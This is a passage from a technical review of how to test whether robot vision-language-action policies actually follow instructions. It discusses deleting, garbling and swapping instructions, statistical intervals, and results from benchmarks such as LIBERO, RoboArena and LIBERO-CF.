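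*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared policies on real robots at seven institutions to limit these problems. An evaluator sets up a scene, writes an instruction and runs two policies back to back from closely matched starting conditions, without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator then gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, says which did better and explains why. In 612 comparisons, evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved more swiftly or confidently. A preference can reflect how a policy moved as well as which task it chose, and an evaluator may prefer one policy even when both did the wrong thing.

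*RoboArena* also lets evaluators choose any scene and task. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, which a swap test requires. The format would still work for a swap test if each pair compared a single policy under two instructions, run in random order from the same starting layout.

The blinding would also need to cover the instruction. Evaluators in *RoboArena* don't know which policy is running, but they know the instruction because they wrote it. Someone who knows the robot should fetch the butter may count a vague movement toward it as an attempt. A second person could watch the video without knowing the instruction and write down which task the robot performed or which object it went for. If two people label the same videos independently, the tester can also report how often they agree.

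Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, extended this kind of blinded comparison to 5,699 pairs of episodes at 124 sites, using four types of robot. In a separate part of the study they trained policies on specific tasks and scored each episode against a checklist. If episode $n$ meets $s_n$ of a task's $K$ criteria, the progress score over $N$ episodes is

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{s_n}{K}.$$

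Partial credit reveals differences that success rates miss. A policy called MolmoAct2 nearly closed a laptop lid in 24 of 25 attempts but fully closed it in only seven. On a humanoid robot, no policy completed any task, yet their average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

In a language test, a robot doing the original task may earn checklist points for steps that the two tasks share, such as opening the same drawer. Nguyen and colleagues also give zero to any episode that an evaluator stops for safety. That is reasonable for measuring whether the robot can do the job, but in a swap test the arm may have been heading for the right object when it was stopped, so the tester should record these stops separately.

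Low success rates also make scoring difficult. In *RoboColosseum*'s comparisons without task-specific training, no system exceeded 13% success in any of six task categories. A language following rate would then be based on a small fraction of the episodes, so labels for the object the robot approached or grasped would be more informative.

*MESA* compares its simulated results with *RoboArena*'s ratings of five policies. The two rankings are broadly similar, with π0.5 and π0-FAST on top. This is some evidence that the simulated scores carry over to real robots, but the ratings reflect overall performance, so the comparison does not validate $L$ in particular.

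### How developers measure instruction following

Developers use the phrase "instruction following" for several measurements. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its robot models, has a category called instruction generalisation, which covers paraphrases, typos, other languages and different levels of detail. Like the reworded LIBERO instructions, these variations leave the task unchanged, so they cannot show whether the policy uses the instruction to choose the task. The extra objects in *GR00T N1*'s tabletop tasks give the policy a choice, but the instructed choice may be the one it would make out of habit.

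*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the report on a later successor to π0.5, measured the share of individual instructions that the robot followed correctly. The test used 14 scenarios, each with a sequence of three to six instructions, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. The rooms were messy and allowed many tasks, so the robot had to use the instruction to choose the right one. This measure gives credit for each correct step, but a single percentage does not show whether the robot failed a step because it chose the wrong task or because it fumbled the right one.

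Ai and colleagues also tested instructions that go against habits in the training data. In the demonstrations of clearing a table, rubbish goes in the trash and dishes go in a separate bin. For "Reverse Bussing", they asked the robot to do the opposite with 12 objects, seven dishes or utensils and five pieces of rubbish. In other demonstrations, food was moved from the fridge to the microwave. For "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", they asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, which nobody had demonstrated. π0.7 did much better on both tasks than π0.5 and π0.6. On the fridge task, π0.7 depended on a second model that turned the instruction into pictures of the desired result.

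Their scoring sheet for Reverse Bussing measures instruction following better than the one for the fridge task. Reverse Bussing gives one point for each object placed in the reversed bin, so a robot that sorts everything in the usual way scores 0 out of 12, and one that sorts at random averages 6. The fridge task has six points, four of which are for opening and closing the two doors, so a robot could earn 67% without moving the plate. The points for taking the plate out of the microwave and putting it in the fridge are much better evidence of whether the robot followed the instruction.

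### What zero successes and unchanged scores show

Suppose a policy never completes the instructed task in 10 episodes. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{10}$. The highest rate that still gives at least a 5% chance of no successes in $n$ episodes is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is about 26% for 10 episodes, 6% for 50 and 1% for 260. Ten failures are thus compatible with a policy that follows the instruction a quarter of the time.

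Perfect scores need the same caution. *RoboColosseum* reports a standard error of zero where a policy completed all 25 attempts. The usual formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$ gives zero there, but by the calculation above the true rate could be as low as 89%. The Wilson interval, which *MESA* uses, avoids this problem and is a better choice near 0% or 100%.

In a blank-instruction test the interesting result is often that the score barely changes. This is a claim that two rates are equivalent, and a failure to find a significant difference does not establish it, since a small enough experiment will never find one. Fang and colleagues measured 98.4% for OpenVLA-OFT on the Object suite with the instruction and 98.2% without it. With 500 episodes in each condition, the 95% margin on the difference is

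$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.984 \times 0.016}{500} + \frac{0.982 \times 0.018}{500}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points. Deleting the instruction could have lowered success by 1.8 points or raised it by 1.4, and a larger drop is unlikely. With 50 episodes in each condition the margin would be about five points.

To claim equivalence, a tester should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, for example three points, and make the claim only if the whole interval lies within that distance of zero. Rates near 50% need many more episodes, about 770 in each condition for a margin of five points.

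The language following rate, $L$, counts only episodes in which the policy completed a task, whether or not it was the instructed one. In *MESA*'s suite of new positions, the diffusion policy attempted 500 episodes and completed a task in 44. It completed the instructed task in five of those 44, so its $L$ was 11.4%, with an interval from 5% to 24%.

### Using the same starting states

Starting both conditions from identical states makes the comparison more precise for the same number of episodes. Some layouts are easier than others, and using the same layouts in both conditions largely cancels out that variation.

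If one policy succeeds from 60 of 100 starting states and another succeeds from 50 of an unrelated 100, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the result is inconclusive. If both policies are instead tested on the same 100 states, there might be 14 states where only the first succeeds and four where only the second does. The other 82 states give the same result for both policies, so they don't help show which is better. The exact McNemar test calculates the probability that 18 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4. That probability is about 3%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

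*MESA* follows this procedure, restoring the same objects and positions in each numbered episode for every policy. In a deletion or swap test, the tester would restore the state and change only the instruction. Policies such as π0 also start each burst of movement from random numbers, so fixing those numbers makes the episodes match more closely. On a physical robot, overlaying the original camera image can help the tester put the objects back.

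However, repeating identical episodes does not show how a policy would do in new ones. Zhao and colleagues report that repeated evaluations of 100 episodes differed by at most five points, which suggests the benchmark is stable. But with a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error for 100 new episodes is about ten points either way.

### Why tasks matter more than repeats

The calculations so far treat episodes as independent, but repeats of one task are not independent evidence about instruction following in general. A policy that hasn't learned the word "ladle" will fail every time someone asks for the ladle. Suppose the 260 failures came from 26 tasks with ten attempts each. If the attempts at each task always turned out alike, they would amount to only 26 observations, and the true rate could be as high as 11% rather than 1%.

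On *MESA*'s suite of new combinations for two arms, π0.5 succeeded in 37.5% of its 750 episodes, but few of the 15 tasks had a success rate near that average. It put the lemon on the cutting board in 94% of attempts and the onion in the bowl in 92%, while its success rates on the three tasks that involved placing two objects were 0%, 2% and 2%. Pooling all episodes gives an interval of 34% to 41%, which is fair for these 15 tasks. To generalize to other tasks of the same kind, one should treat each task's success rate as a single observation, which gives an interval of roughly 17% to 58%.

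More attempts at the same 15 tasks would hardly narrow the second interval, so a tester who wants general conclusions should run more tasks with fewer repeats of each. When the measure is a ratio such as $L$, a bootstrap over tasks gives a suitable interval. The tester draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the episodes of each task together, recalculates $L$, and repeats this a few thousand times. If several tasks share a scene, the tester should draw scenes instead of tasks. Publishing the four outcomes for each task lets readers repeat the calculation and see whether a few tasks account for the result.

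None of these intervals covers differences between training runs. *MESA* trained one version of each policy and notes that its intervals exclude the variation from retraining with a different random seed. A single training run is enough to evaluate the resulting policy, but a claim about the training method requires several runs.

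## Removing or garbling the instruction

The tester changes only the text a trained policy receives, keeping the network's weights and the starting states the same, and counts how often the robot still completes the original task. Jiang and colleagues also kept the random seeds, time limits and image processing the same for every version of the instruction. On RoboTwin 2.0 they ran each of the 50 tasks 100 times per version.

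The tester should also rerun the correct instruction instead of copying its score from the developer. Fang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues list the same four LIBERO scores for π0.5 with the correct instruction: 98.8%, 98.2%, 98.0% and 92.4%. These scores probably come from a common published source, because π0.5 starts each burst of movement from random numbers, and two separate sets of runs would rarely agree to a tenth of a point on all four suites. With a copied baseline, the tester can't match the starting states across conditions, so the comparison is less precise, and any difference in software looks like an effect of the instruction.

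The input produced by an empty instruction also differs between policies. When Fang and colleagues trained vision-only versions of their policies, they gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction inside its usual prompt, so the fixed words around it remained. For π0 and π0.5, they dropped the language tokens altogether. Testers should save and publish the exact text that reaches the network.

The table shows the common replacements, using "put the bowl on the stove" as the original.

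| Replacement | Example | What the policy loses | What it still receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | (no text) | Every word | At most the fixed words of the prompt |
| Nonsense characters | "fdsgfdsgsd" | All meaning | A sign that there is some text |
| Generic command | "Do something" | Action, object and place | A grammatical command |
| Shuffled words | "stove the on bowl put the" | Word order | The whole vocabulary |
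| Masked words | "put the … on … stove" | A random share of the words | The other words, in order |
| Random nouns | "put the volcano on the stove" | The names of some or all objects | Verbs, prepositions and sentence structure |
| Unrelated sentence | "The rusty trophy is resting next to the whale" | The whole request | Ordinary English |

### Why rewording hardly hurt OpenVLA-OFT

Fei and colleagues used the blank instruction to find out why rewording had hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance so little. If the policy understood the new wording or matched a few keywords, it should fail without any words, but it should still succeed if it relied mainly on the images.

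On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT's performance barely changed. The researchers concluded that it behaves like a policy that maps images to movements and ignores language. That is a fair description of its behaviour on Object, but not on LIBERO as a whole. They report a significant drop only on Long, and suggest that longer tasks force the policy to attend to the instruction. Later tests of the same policy found a much larger drop on Goal, as the suite's 10% ceiling would suggest. Swapped labels for Long and Goal would explain the discrepancy, but so might something else, and the later figures are safer to use.

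The keyword hypothesis, which Fei and colleagues thought unlikely, is also worth reconsidering. Their rewritten instructions came from all four suites, and in three of these the task can largely be inferred from the scene. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, reworded only the instructions in Goal, the remaining suite. When they substituted synonyms, π0.5 succeeded in 95.0% of episodes and π0 in 91.4%. When they described objects without naming them, for example calling a wine bottle a sealed container for grape-based drinks, π0.5 fell to 30.4% and π0 to 7.4%. They did not test OpenVLA-OFT, but for these two policies familiar names clearly matter when the scene does not determine the task.

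### Success without any words

Fang and colleagues ran the blank-instruction test on three policies and reported each suite separately. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Correct | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Blank | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0 | Correct | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
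| π0 | Blank | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | Correct | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| π0.5 | Blank | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

Without the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's average score falls by 28 points. About four fifths of the total fall comes from Goal, where the policy loses nearly everything, while it loses almost nothing on Object. The average alone therefore gives the false impression that the policy relies moderately on the instruction. The ceilings for a policy that ignores language average 75% over the four suites, so OpenVLA-OFT's 69.1% without the instruction is close to the maximum.

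The 10.0% on Goal is consistent with a policy that performs the same default task every time. The policy receives the same scene and the same empty instruction in all 500 episodes, and only the success check differs. If the arm always puts the bowl on the stove, for example, it passes the 50 episodes that check for that and fails the other 450. An arm that chose one of the ten tasks at random would also average 10%, so per-task scores are needed to distinguish the two. One score near 100% and nine near zero point to a default task, while ten scores near 10% point to random choice.

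Multiplying the Goal average by ten gives an upper limit on how often the arm completes any of the ten tasks. For π0 that limit is about 34%, so it completed none of them in at least about two thirds of the episodes. If the blank instruction had only hidden which task the user wanted, π0 should still have completed some task most of the time, so deleting the words evidently also disrupted its control of the arm.

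### Nonsense, random nouns and unrelated sentences

Zhou and colleagues replaced a request for the salad dressing with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx". The arm followed nearly the same path as before and grasped the dressing. They describe this experiment as qualitative, so it shows that a policy can act as usual when its instruction is nonsense, but not how often that happens.

Xie and Alanwar measured success rates with instructions at six levels of damage, the worst being gibberish and no text at all. With unreadable instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still completed nearly every episode on the Object suite and about 10% on Goal. On Spatial it completed 61–64%, but it tended to succeed at each task either almost always or almost never, so even the average for a single suite can mislead. A version trained on all four suites together reached 82–86% on Spatial, so the choice of training data can change a blank-instruction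 score by 20 points.

Jiang and colleagues tried two kinds of garbling that keep ordinary words. For random nouns, a program replaced each object name it found in the instruction with a noun from a list of 99, such as "volcano" or "umbrella". For random sentences, it replaced the whole instruction with one of ten templates, filled with nouns, verbs and adjectives chosen without regard to the scene. Each cell below gives the success rates, in percent, with the original instruction, random nouns and a random sentence.

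| Suite or setting | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8 / 99.0 / 66.4 | 97.7 / 96.6 / 53.2 | 98.2 / 73.6 / 37.4 | 98.5 / 90.4 / 75.2 |
| Object | 98.2 / 96.6 / 64.9 | 98.5 / 94.4 / 52.8 | 100.0 / 92.6 / 87.0 | 99.6 / 83.4 / 49.2 |
| Goal | 98.0 / 81.5 / 11.7 | 97.5 / 75.2 / 4.0 | 97.0 / 49.0 / 4.8 | 97.2 / 61.4 / 12.0 |
| Long | 92.4 / 94.2 / 78.6 | 94.4 / 87.4 / 59.6 | 95.2 / 82.2 / 47.6 | 98.5 / 89.6 / 79.8 |
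| RoboTwin 2.0, plain | 72.8 / 60.3 / 48.9 | 69.5 / 58.2 / 48.4 | 91.9 / 81.6 / 51.0 | 92.9 / 82.6 / 59.6 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised | 71.3 / 56.1 / 47.0 | 67.4 / 48.9 / 42.1 | 91.8 / 76.6 / 38.8 | 91.6 / 76.4 / 48.6 |

With random sentences, all four policies fall to between 4% and 12% on Goal, roughly at the ceiling. With random nouns they stay far above it, so those garbled instructions must still have contained information about the task.

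For LIBERO, the program replaced only names on a list of 45, which does not include "stove". "Put the bowl on the stove" therefore keeps its destination, and "turn on the stove" does not change. The list also lacks soup, milk, ketchup, orange juice and salad dressing, the targets of five of the ten Object tasks. In those tasks, the program would have replaced "basket" but left the target's name in place. So π0.5's 96.6% on Object with random nouns is poor evidence that it ignores object names. Printing and reading the garbled instructions before running the robot would reveal such gaps.

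The losses on RoboTwin 2.0 need a different explanation. FastWAM drops from 91.9% to 51.0% in plain scenes when it receives random sentences. A small policy did as well on this benchmark when trained without language as when trained with it, so the images identify the task. FastWAM's drop therefore did not come from losing information it needed.

### Shuffled and masked words

Zhan and colleagues tested a wider range of replacements on π0 and π0.5. For the masked versions they replaced each word with a mask marker at a set probability. Object and Goal show the contrast best (success rates in percent):

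| Instruction | π0, Object | π0, Goal | π0.5, Object | π0.5, Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8 | 95.8 | 98.4 | 97.2 |
| Shuffled | 97.4 | 91.6 | 98.8 | 94.8 |
| 20% masked | 90.2 | 74.8 | 97.4 | 89.6 |
| 40% masked | 75.0 | 33.0 | 90.8 | 67.6 |
| 60% masked | 51.0 | 10.0 | 79.2 | 43.4 |
| 80% masked | 13.6 | 5.4 | 63.2 | 24.6 |
| "Do something" | 43.4 | 2.2 | 56.2 | 10.8 |
| Blank | 41.2 | 4.6 | 51.8 | 11.4 |

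Shuffling the instruction's words made little difference, even on Goal. Each of Goal's ten instructions uses a different set of words, so a policy can tell them apart without regard to order, and the result doesn't show that the policies can unscramble a sentence. A test of word order would need two tasks whose instructions differ only in word order, such as putting the bowl on the plate and putting the plate on the bowl.

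Masking more of the instruction gradually lowers π0.5's success on Goal, as expected if the policy identifies the task from the remaining words. But π0 did worse with 80% of the words masked than with an empty instruction. Its success rate was 13.6% with the masked instruction and 41.2% with the empty one on Object, and 0.8% and 29.8% on Spatial. Missing information cannot explain this difference, because the masked instruction contains at least as much information as the empty one. The mask markers, which do not occur in ordinary instructions, probably disrupted the policy.

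### When the input is unfamiliar

The size of the drop does not measure how much a policy relies on meaning. π0 had the largest drop of the three policies that Fang and colleagues tested, but it also collapsed on Object, where a vision-only policy succeeds almost every time.

A vision-only policy makes it possible to split the drop in two. Let $S_{\text{full}}$ be the full policy's success with the correct instruction, $S_{\text{blank}}$ its success with the instruction deleted, and $S_{\text{vis}}$ the success of a policy trained without instructions on the same demonstrations. Then

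$$S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{blank}} = (S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{vis}}) + (S_{\text{vis}} - S_{\text{blank}}).$$

The first bracket is what the instruction adds to what a policy can learn from images. The second is how much worse the trained policy does without an instruction than a policy trained without instructions. With the vision-only scores from *LangForce*, π0's drop of 72.0 points on Object splits into −0.8 and 72.8, and its drop of 92.4 points on Goal splits into 86.0 and 6.4. The vision-only policy in *LangForce* is a different network from π0, so a vision-only version of π0 would give a cleaner split, but the 72.8-point gap on Object is too large for the difference in networks to explain.

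A large second bracket can have two causes. The policy may have learned to use the words even though the scene made them unnecessary, or the altered input may be so unlike the training data that the policy moves incorrectly. Every demonstration comes with an English instruction, so an ordinary policy is never trained to act without one.

Other experiments show that unfamiliar text can itself lower a policy's success rate. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.6% of episodes in French and 97.8% in Spanish, but only 76.0% in Chinese and 73.2% in Arabic. It completes about 98% with no instruction, so a correct instruction in Arabic was worse than none. On the Goal suite, its success rate fell to between 6% and 15% with every translation.

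The effect of a blank instruction also varies widely between policies on the same suite. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that, without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed 96.0% of Object episodes, π0.5 31.6% and SmolVLA none, though all three completed about 90% or more with one. Another version of SmolVLA, trained on the simulated MetaWorld tasks, kept 82.0% on the easy ones. The zero on Object is therefore weak evidence about whether those scenes require language, or about SmolVLA's design in general. Comparing suites within one policy is safer, because the policy's reaction to a blank input varies less. π0.5, for instance, scored 31.6% on Object and 5.8% on Goal.

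A drop in success also does not show that the policy uses the instruction to choose the object. Random sentences cut π0.5's success on Object by a third, but Jiang and colleagues found that the same model mostly ignored requests for a different item.

### What deletion can establish

The conclusion depends on both the score and the scene:

| After deleting the instruction | The scene identifies the task | The scene leaves the task open |
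|---|---|---|
| Success stays high | The policy does not need the instruction here | Either the images contain a hidden cue or the deletion failed |
| Success falls | The policy had learned to use the words, or the blank input disrupted it, or both | The instruction was selecting the task, perhaps only as a label |

This test is most conclusive when the score doesn't change and the tester has run enough episodes to rule out a meaningful drop. Success in those scenes is then no evidence that the policy follows instructions, though the policy may still use language elsewhere. With the same kind of deletion, OpenVLA-OFT loses 0.2 points on Object and 88 points on Goal.

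Any policy's score will fall on Goal without a usable instruction, so the suite is most useful for checking the test itself. If a policy still scored 90% there, the tester should suspect that the old instruction was reaching the network, for example through a stored encoding of the text.

Researchers disagree about whether a high score with a blank instruction is good. Fei and colleagues treat it as a defect, while Zhan and colleagues include the blank instruction and "Do something" in a robustness average, where higher scores are better. Rewarding high scores makes sense for shuffled words or paraphrases, because the text still contains the user's wish. An empty instruction expresses no wish, so a robot that fetches the soup anyway is repeating learned behavior. Zhao and colleagues argue that movements made without a valid target should not count as success, which is the better rule for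 a test of instruction following. A robustness average should leave out the blank instruction and "Do something".

### Controls for unfamiliar input

The most direct control is to train a policy as usual, but with the instruction deleted from a random share of the training examples. Because the policy has then seen empty instructions in training, a drop in performance when the instruction is removed is more likely to reflect the missing information.

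Zhan and colleagues trained new versions of π0 and π0.5 for a guidance method that amplifies the difference between the outputs with and without the instruction. A blank instruction should leave no difference to amplify, so any change in the score probably comes from the new weights. With blank instructions, the new π0 completed 95.4% of Object episodes, up from 41.2%, but only 6.8% of Goal episodes. The new π0.5 scored 87.0% on Spatial, 99.4% on Object, 10.8% on Goal and 84.8% on Long, within about three points of the vision-only policy in *LangForce* on every suite. Practice with blank instructions is a plausible cause, since training for this kind of guidance usually includes it.

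However, dropping instructions during training can also change how a policy responds to the ones it receives. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 this way and used it with their own guidance method. When they asked for a different task in scenes from Spatial, it completed the instructed task in 3.7% of episodes and the original one in 86.5%. The ordinary π0.5 completed them in 24.4% and 56.9%. The control therefore shows what a network of this design can do from images once it has been trained with blank instructions. It cannot replace the original policy in the test, and a tester should report results for both.

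A tester who cannot retrain the policy can replace the instruction with a training instruction from another scene, which has familiar wording but doesn't apply. The tester should also record what the arm did in the failed episodes. If it went to the usual object and fumbled it, the blank input probably upset its control, but if it completed some other task, it had lost the information about which task to do. Fang and colleagues plotted where π0.5 closed its gripper in 50 trials without an instruction, and most grasps were still around the original task's object. Zhao and colleagues found that π0.5, given an empty instruction on their benchmark, reached some object in every episode and lifted one in 64%.

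## Asking for a different task in the same scene

A robot with no instruction has no correct task, so a deletion test can only measure how often it still does the usual one. A swap test gives it a different task. If the tester asks for the butter in a scene where the usual task is to deliver the soup, a policy that follows the instruction delivers the butter, a policy that infers the task from the scene delivers the soup, and a policy that cannot handle the new task delivers neither. The new instruction is also an ordinary sentence, often one from the training data, so unfamiliar input is less likely to cause a failure than it is after a deletion.

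Blanking the instruction and asking for a different task can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a policy follows its instructions. With a blank instruction, π0's success on LIBERO's Object suite fell from 98.8% to 26.8%. When Fang and colleagues asked for other items in the same scenes, π0 never completed the requested task, and it completed the original one in 45.0% of episodes. The words helped π0 move competently but did not determine which item it fetched.

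### Setting up a swap

1. Choose an alternative that the cameras can see and the arm can reach. Each Object scene contains six grocery items, so Jiang and colleagues could request five alternatives in each of the ten scenes.
2. Confirm that the task is physically possible. For *LangGap*, a benchmark of new tasks in LIBERO's scenes, Hou and Zhao checked in the simulator that the arm could grasp the object and reach the destination. Having a scripted controller complete the task is stronger proof, and they collected such demonstrations for 16 of their 59 new tasks.
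3. Write a success check for the new task, and keep the check for the original one.
4. Restore the same starting state for every instruction, so that only the text differs.
5. Score both tasks in every episode, along with any other task that the scene allows.

The tester should also run the original instruction from the same starting states. If the policy often fails the task it was trained on, its failures on a new task are only weak evidence that it ignores the instruction. In Hou and Zhao's tests, π0 completed 48.3% of the original tasks and 8.6% of the new ones, while SmolVLA completed 38.0% and 6.4%. Their π0.5 completed 93.8% of the original tasks, so its failures on the new ones are stronger evidence.

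Some suites offer no ready-made swaps. Xie and Alanwar found none in Spatial, because its ten tasks share one goal and differ only in where the objects start. Running a swap test there requires writing new tasks.

### Requesting another item for the basket

The Object suite allows an unusually clean swap because each of its ten items is the target in one scene and appears in several others. When a tester uses "Pick up the milk and place it in the basket" in the ketchup scene, the policy has already trained on that exact instruction and learned to put the milk in the basket, but from a different arrangement of groceries.

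Fei and colleagues ran this swap on several policies, and success rates fell nearly to zero, with the steepest drop for OpenVLA-OFT. In almost all the recordings they examined, the arm carried out the original task instead of doing nothing, which would also have produced a low score on the new task.

Jiang and colleagues measured both outcomes. They also counted committed approaches to an item, including those where the arm failed to pick it up. Each cell below gives the share of episodes with a committed approach, followed by the share in which the arm succeeded.

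| Policy | Setting | Original item | Requested item |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Object | 86.5% / 69.5% | 13.0% / 11.5% |
| π0.5 | Six real scenes | 80.8% / 74.2% | 10.8% / 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO-Object | 96.5% / 90.9% | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Six real scenes | 94.2% / 90.8% | 4.2% / 3.3% |
| FastWAM | LIBERO-Object | 98.3% / 95.0% | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA | LIBERO-Object | 96.3% / 84.4% | 1.8% / 1.3% |

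The two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, did no better than π0.5, so learning to predict video did not make them follow the new instruction. GR00T N1.7 hardly ever moved toward the requested object, although it reached the right object fairly often in InstructMove's scenes.

Poor handling explains little of the failure in the simulated scenes. When π0.5 went for the requested item, it completed the task about 88% of the time (11.5 out of 13.0), versus about 80% when it went for the original item. The 88% could overstate its skill, because it may have gone for the requested item mainly in the easier scenes. But better handling would not have fixed the 86.5% of episodes in which it made the wrong choice.

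The wording still affected how often some policies completed the original task. On the Object tasks, an unrelated sentence cut GR00T N1.7's success to 52.8%, while a request for a different item left it at 90.9%. LingBot-VA succeeded 49.2% of the time with an unrelated sentence and 84.4% with a request for a different item. Apparently, a sentence of the familiar form was enough to trigger the usual behaviour, whichever item it named.

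Results for π0.5 vary widely between studies of this same suite. It completed the requested task in 5.8% of episodes for Fang and colleagues, 11.5% for Jiang and colleagues, 28% for Xie and Alanwar and 37.7% for Hou and Zhao. Several differences could be responsible:

- Xie and Alanwar used a version of π0.5 from the LeRobot library, while Fang and colleagues used the developers' own release for LIBERO.
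- Hou and Zhao tested 22 swaps in this suite, whereas Jiang and colleagues requested every alternative in every scene. Success on Hou and Zhao's individual object swaps, across all suites, ranged from 0% to 80%, so the choice of swaps can change the average considerably.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Anyone reporting a result such as "π0.5 follows 28% of swapped instructions" therefore needs to give the exact version of the policy and the list of swaps.

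### LIBERO-CF

Fang and colleagues extended the swap test to 50 tasks in LIBERO's scenes and called the result LIBERO-CF, for "counterfactual". They tested OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0.5 and X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters. They ran each task 50 times, or 2,500 episodes per policy. Each table cell gives faithful success, then biased success.

| Suite | Tasks | What the new instruction requests | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 | X-VLA |
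|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | 15 | An object that was only background in the original tasks | 1.1% / 80.7% | 34.4% / 19.1% | 24.4% / 56.9% | 3.2% / 58.9% |
| CF-Object | 10 | A different object | 0.0% / 97.6% | 0.0% / 45.0% | 5.8% / 66.8% | 0.0% / 50.2% |
| CF-Long | 10 | Several steps with new targets | 0.2% / 54.4% | 1.1% / 63.1% | 15.8% / 50.4% | 47.6% / 9.1% |
| CF-OOD | 15 | An object absent from the LIBERO training data | 0.1% / 81.7% | 2.7% / 52.9% | 6.9% / 69.6% | 4.4% / 38.8% |
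| Average | 50 | | 0.4% / 78.6% | 9.6% / 45.0% | 13.2% / 60.9% | 13.8% / 39.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT almost never completed the requested task. On CF-Object, it completed the original task in 97.6% of episodes when instructed to do a different one. Deleting the instruction had also barely changed its score on the Object suite, so the text had almost no effect on what it did there.

π0.5 completed the requested task more often, but on average it was still more than four times as likely to complete the original. The two outcomes add up to 74.1%, so in at least a quarter of episodes it completed neither.

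X-VLA's average is misleading because nearly all of it comes from CF-Long, where X-VLA completed the requested task about five times as often as the original one. On the other three suites, its faithful success averages only 2.5%. Fang and colleagues describe X-VLA's failures as similar to those of the other policies, which is true on those three suites but not on CF-Long.

Low faithful success on CF-OOD is weaker evidence of a vision shortcut, because a policy may fail to recognise the requested object. But π0.5 completed the original task almost as often on CF-Object (66.8%) as on CF-OOD (69.6%), so failure to recognise the object can't be the whole explanation.

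### Where the gripper closed, and what happened without the usual object

Success rates can hide a partial response to the instruction, so Fang and colleagues mapped where π0.5 closed its gripper in 50 trials of pick-and-place tasks from CF-Spatial. With the original instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the original object. When the instruction named another object, some grasps moved to that object while others stayed around the original. The new words influenced π0.5, but too weakly to reliably determine which object it grasped.

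To find out how much the original object contributed to the failures, they removed it from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same instructions.

| Policy | Touched the named object, original present | Original removed | Completed the task, original present | Original removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 31.9% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% | 92.7% | 34.4% | 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% | 68.5% | 24.4% | 54.4% |
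| Average | 39.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

Average success doubled once the usual object was gone. π0.5 could evidently complete the new tasks in at least 54.4% of episodes without that object, so lack of skill cannot explain all its failures when the object was present. π0 touched the named object in 92.7% of episodes but completed the task in only 51.1%, so most of its remaining failures came after it had reached the right object.

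The policies may have scored higher without following the instruction, because removing an object leaves fewer wrong choices, and an arm that reaches for whatever is left will sometimes touch the right thing. A tester can check this by leaving the original object out and asking for two of the remaining objects in turn. If the arm goes to the same one both times, its success on that object did not come from following the instruction.

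### Which part of the instruction changed

Besides the object named in the instruction, Hou and Zhao changed the destination, the description of where an object stands, and the action. They ran each of the 59 new tasks 20 times with π0.5.

| What changed | Example | Tasks | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The ramekin in place of the bowl | 38 | 223 of 760 (29.3%) |
| Spatial description | The other of two identical bowls | 5 | 11 of 100 (11.0%) |
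| Drawer action | Opening a drawer in place of moving a bowl | 3 | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |
| Destination | The stove in place of the plate | 13 | 0 of 260 |

The averages for the smaller groups depend heavily on single tasks. Nine of the 11 successes with a new spatial description came from one task. The arm opened the middle drawer in 13 of 20 episodes, the top drawer in six and the bottom drawer in none. Success on object changes also varied by suite. π0.5 completed 37.7% of them in Object and 33.8% in Goal, but only 1.9% in Spatial, where the new targets were a ramekin and a box of cookies.

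Hou and Zhao conclude that π0.5 neglects the destination more than any other part of the instruction. The robot had no successes in 260 episodes, but those episodes cover only 13 tasks, 12 of them in Spatial. If repeats of each task always turned out alike, the true success rate could be as high as 21%. Hou and Zhao also report only whether the robot completed the new task, so we can't tell from their result whether the bowl ended up on the usual plate.

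π0.5 does know how to put a bowl on a stove, because that is one of the ten tasks in Goal. It completed 97.0% of the original Goal episodes, which leaves only six failures in 200. Even if all six came from the stove task, it succeeded there in at least 14 of 20 attempts. In Spatial, it never delivered the bowl to the stove in 80 episodes that asked for it. The stove's position and the rest of the scene may make the movement harder there, but a general inability to perform the task is not a plausible explanation.

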